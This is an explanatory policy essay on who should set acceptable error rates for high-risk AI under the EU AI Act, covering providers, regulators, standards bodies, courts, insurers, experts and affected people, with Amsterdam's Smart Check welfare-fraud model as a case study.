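In the European Union, the company that develops a high-risk AI system, called the provider, mostly decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. If a benefits agency buys fraud-detection software, the vendor makes this judgement, even though the agency uses the software and has to answer to the people it wrongly accuses.

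Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. That comes close to requiring a failure budget, but the provider chooses the number. One vendor could allow its software to flag 1 in 1,000 honest claims and another 1 in 100, and nothing in Article 9 settles which rate is too high.

These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Providers of systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and benefits, now have until December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

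### What "acceptable" demands

*Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the drafts of Article 9 while the EU was still negotiating them. The European Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a strict-sounding phrase that had already caused trouble in the EU's rules for medical devices.

In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let device makers consider costs when deciding whether a risk was low enough. The revised standard required them to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop, since a manufacturer can nearly always add one more safeguard. The strict rule also encouraged companies to hide their reasoning, as some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate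 document.

Under the European Parliament's draft, the test was instead whether a provider had "reasonably" judged the risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain what that would involve using four questions from negligence law: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour, for example, would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless.

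For the benefits agency's software, the last question is how many fraud cases it would miss if the vendor raised its operating threshold. The answers can also weaken the vendor's case. If the software saves £50,000 a year and wrongly stops 400 families' payments, the risk is probably unacceptable even if nobody knows how to build better software.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino want providers to give risk more weight than cost. They suggest Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, under which a provider can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

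The final Act combines language from the drafts. It requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", Parliament's phrase, but omits "reasonably" from the judgement of what is acceptable. Providers therefore can't be sure whether they may refuse a feasible safeguard because of its cost. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as a whole as a balancing exercise, which would allow some consideration of cost.

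### Uses that the law bans outright

The Act bans some uses of AI outright, so a company that sells a banned system can't defend itself by showing that the system harmed only one person in a million. The Act already banned social scoring by governments, among other practices, and since December 2, 2026 it has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

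Probability still plays a part even in the Act's bans. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, for example, applies only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Someone must decide whether a 5% chance of such harm is reasonably likely, and Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act partly leaves this assessment to the company too.

### Why operators prefer a loose budget

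The advantage of letting companies set their own budgets is that they know their systems best. A lender can see which applications its software handles badly, what a safeguard costs and how quickly it could fix a fault. An outsider without this knowledge might set a budget that is impossible to meet, or allow more failures than the lender could easily achieve.

But the lender doesn't bear most of the harm. Suppose its software handles 1 million loan applications a year and wrongly refuses 2,000 people. Staff could check the doubtful cases for £500,000 a year and cut wrongful refusals to 1,000. Each wrongful refusal costs the lender £100 in lost profit and the applicant £800, because the applicant has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

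| | Cost of the check | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Applicants | £0 | £800,000 |
| Together | £500,000 | £900,000 |

The check is worth doing, but the lender would lose £400,000 by doing it. The lender can skip the check if the ceiling is 2 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications, but not if it is 1 per 1,000. A lender that sets its own ceiling therefore has a £400,000 incentive to choose the higher one. Abbas and colleagues argue that an operator using their framework, RADE, shouldn't set its budgets or the price of the harm alone, because it can make more systems look acceptable by loosening the budgets or lowering the price.

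Competition adds to the pressure. In early 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted from AI and speed up its product reviews. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that it made the change to keep up with OpenAI rather than because it had reconsidered what was good for the public.

A company that can't raise the ceiling may still be able to choose how to calculate the harm rate compared with it. Gasiola and colleagues warn about this kind of "risk hacking." *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes the same problem with fairness, where a company can pick whichever measure makes its system look fair. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report their estimates under several interpretations. A vendor would then have to publish its harm rate per claim, per person and per year.

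### What AI developers have committed to

The safety policies of the largest AI developers show what companies do when they can decide for themselves. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the policies of 12 companies. These policies cover catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. They don't cover wrongful fraud flags or biased hiring, so the scores are only indirect evidence about budgets for everyday harms.

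A score of 0% means the researchers found no evidence of a practice, and 100% means the highest standard they could expect. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Nearly every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about the tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums.

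Several companies have stated how bad an outcome must be for their policies to cover it. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company stated what probability of such an outcome it would accept, so nobody can tell whether a 1% chance is within its tolerance or a thousand times too high.

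Some policies also measure risk against what competitors' models can already do. If every company does this, each can justify a slightly riskier model by pointing to the others, and the industry's standards may fall without any company breaking its own rules.

The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also rely on a framework that SaferAI's own researchers designed. Still, anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

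California law may discourage companies from adding a numeric limit to their safety frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that promised "no more than 1 in 10,000" would be easier to fine than one that promised to keep risks "low".

A company can at least separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles for this in the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This should help a company keep to its limit, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in setting that limit.

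### Regulators

A regulator doesn't lose revenue when it lowers a limit, and elected politicians can hold it to account. Campos and colleagues therefore think regulators should set the tolerance for advanced AI through a democratic process, as US aviation authorities do for catastrophic failures in aircraft. The European Commission took a similar view of risk in general in 2000, when it called choosing an acceptable level "an eminently political responsibility". But it hasn't published such a level for AI.

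At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. That February, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) said there was still no common definition of an intolerable risk. The paper is about the most capable models, but it counts large-scale discrimination among the intolerable risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

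Unjust treatment varies more in severity than workplace death does, so a regulator would need many ceilings. It would also depend on operators for the data used to set them.

The regulator and the operator may also belong to the same government. A minister who wants to save money on benefits has much the same reason as the lender to prefer a high ceiling. In that case, a parliament or a court may be a better check than an agency that reports to the minister.

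### Standards bodies

The Act relies on technical standards to fill in its details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that standards written for the Act will help providers show that they comply. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is preparing one on risk management, prEN 18228. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

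The draft doesn't set the number either. According to a summary by DIN, Germany's standards institute, the draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A vendor that chose a ceiling of 1 wrongful flag in 100 and applied it consistently might therefore meet this requirement just as well as one that chose 1 in 10,000.

The standard is also late. National standards bodies began considering the draft on May 7, 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a planned publication date of March 30, 2027. If the committee meets that date, providers will have about eight months to apply the standard before the first deadline. A related standard on quality management has already applied since October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory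 purposes*.

The committee may be right to leave the number out. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders, who know how to specify a test but have little experience with human rights. Charities and community groups could balance them, but many lack the money to take part, don't qualify for membership or have no real influence once they join.

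The process is also hard to follow from outside. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The group that complained to her had earlier questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and range of experts.

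Even without choosing a ceiling, a standards body could specify how providers count failures, how many cases they must examine and what they must do when reviewers disagree. That would remove much of the room for risk hacking.

### Courts and insurers

Judges routinely weigh one person's rights against another's interests, and they have the constitutional authority to do it. They also hear from somebody who was harmed, which a committee drafting a standard may never do. An operator that has to explain itself to a judge can't justify itself just by reporting that it stayed within its own budget.

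A court decides one case at a time, after the harm has happened. Meding notes that fundamental rights in the EU have no fixed ranking and that judges have to balance them case by case. A ruling that an agency treated one woman unfairly doesn't establish whether 10 or 100 such errors a month would be tolerable. Legal scholars also doubt that courts can judge the trade-offs in designing a complex system, such as how many more frauds the agency would miss if it had fewer false positives. Courts also see only the cases of people who sue.

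Insurers have a more direct reason to count failures, because they pay for some of them. An insurer that covered the benefits agency might charge less if staff checked every flag, or refuse to cover software that nobody had tested. It could also compare many operators, which no single operator can do.

The weakness of insurance is that premiums reflect only the harms that lead to claims. Suppose the agency wrongly flags 400 people, each flag does £1,000 of damage, and only the 60 people who win their appeals receive compensation. The insurer pays £60,000 for £400,000 of harm, so its premium would reflect about 15% of the damage. Insurance limits harm well only if the law first makes operators compensate everyone they wrong.

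### Independent experts

Many experts think limits set by outsiders would work, at least for the most capable models. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce severe risks from large general-purpose models. One was a "red line" set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation. A company that crossed it would have to halt development or deployment immediately.

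Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on whether the risk was disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, or weapons and other threats to public safety. More experts agreed that independent audits before release (62–87%) and reporting of safety incidents (70–91%) would be effective.

These figures don't show that most experts want such limits. Uuk and colleagues warn that someone can think a measure would work without supporting its adoption, for example because it would cost too much. They also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator supervised it, which makes any measure look better. Only a quarter of the 303 people they invited finished the survey, and 8% of those who did worked in industry.

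Experts are most useful for measuring how often a system fails, and independent committees already do similar work for patients in clinical trials. But they can't determine from statistics alone how many false accusations a society should tolerate, and they may never have had to apply for benefits themselves.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

People who have been through a fraud investigation know the harm an error can do, and they would have to live with the next one. Amsterdam consulted such people when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city was unusually open about the project, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, used the city's own code and results. By contrast, Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code designed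 to test whether its similar model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers had.

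The city had to choose what to equalise. The table shows four measures for its original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

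The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, so a city that wanted to deny bias against foreigners could have published only the last figure. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal share of that burden.

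This choice is defensible, but it can disadvantage honest people in a group with many faulty applications. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each and the model wrongly flags 50 in each, so the groups are equal by the city's measure. If 900 people in the first group and 500 in the second needed no investigation, such a person's risk of being wrongly flagged is 5.6% in the first group and 10% in the second.

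The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By its chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

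Before the model went live, the city consulted the Participatieraad, a council representing the people most affected. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council raised concerns about bias and the use of personal data. It also identified variables that might lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes in response.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had mostly reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations went up instead of down, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

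The journalists think the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags, but the journalists couldn't explain why the bias had changed direction. Privacy law required the city to run the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences between groups don't mean much.

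The city's platform describes the pilot more favorably. According to the platform, the pilot did well on the chosen measures, and the city council ended it because council members shared the Participatieraad's concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, which is more convincing because they published the figures.

Amsterdam is therefore only a partial example of affected people setting a tolerance. The Participatieraad influenced what information the model used, and its objections may have helped end the project. But the city chose the measure of fairness, and Lighthouse Reports describes no maximum gap or error rate that would have stopped the pilot automatically. Even so, the city published its aims before testing the model in real use, and it ended the project when the model missed them.

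A benefits agency that wanted claimants to help choose the number could offer them a concrete choice, as the researchers did with the eye patients who ranked ways of deciding on their treatment. These options are invented:

| Option | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Wait for most payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 1,000 | 1 day |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 5 days |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks |

Most claimants might choose A if they expected never to be flagged. The 1% with irregular earnings, who would suffer most of the errors, might choose C and lose the vote. The agency would therefore need to ask that group separately and give its answer more weight than its share of the vote. It should also pay participants, since those with the most at stake may be the least able to attend unpaid.

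### Dividing the work

Most proposals split the decision between several of these groups. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance eventually. Until then, they say, a developer should state its own, consult the public and seek guidance from any willing regulator. If its tolerance is much looser than other industries', it should publish its reasons, for example in a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

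Abbas and colleagues would let the source of the limit depend on the field. In medicine it might come from regulation, and elsewhere from independent overseers or the communities at risk. At a minimum, they want operators to publish their budgets and the reasons for them so that others can object. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want a regulator with political legitimacy to write guidance with civil society groups, and providers to apply it to their own systems. They also note that under the draft Act, the Commission could write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to protect fundamental rights.

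These proposals fit together fairly well if each group handles the part of the budget that it is best placed to decide.

| Part of the budget | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | Regulator and the people exposed | They know which errors do the most damage |
| Unit, time window and method | Standards body | Operators can't each pick the most flattering calculation |
| Ceiling | Regulator or parliament | The choice is political, and voters can object to it |
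| Whether the operator kept to it | Independent auditor | The operator gains from a favourable result |
| Consequence of a breach | Regulator, in advance | The operator loses money when the system stops |
| Any stricter limit | Operator | It knows what it can achieve |

The last row matters because a public ceiling must be one most competent operators can meet, so some could do much better. Suppose the ceiling is 1 wrongful flag per 1,000 claims and one vendor achieves 1 in 5,000. If auditors publish the results, agencies can choose that vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to keep improving.

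That reason disappears if the regulator responds by lowering everyone's ceiling to 1 in 5,000, much as Britain's nuclear regulator tightened its radiation targets when the industry improved. The vendor would then have spent money on an advantage that lasted a few months, and next time it might hide its progress. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by scheduling reviews in advance, say every five years, and giving the vendor that long to profit from being better than its competitors.
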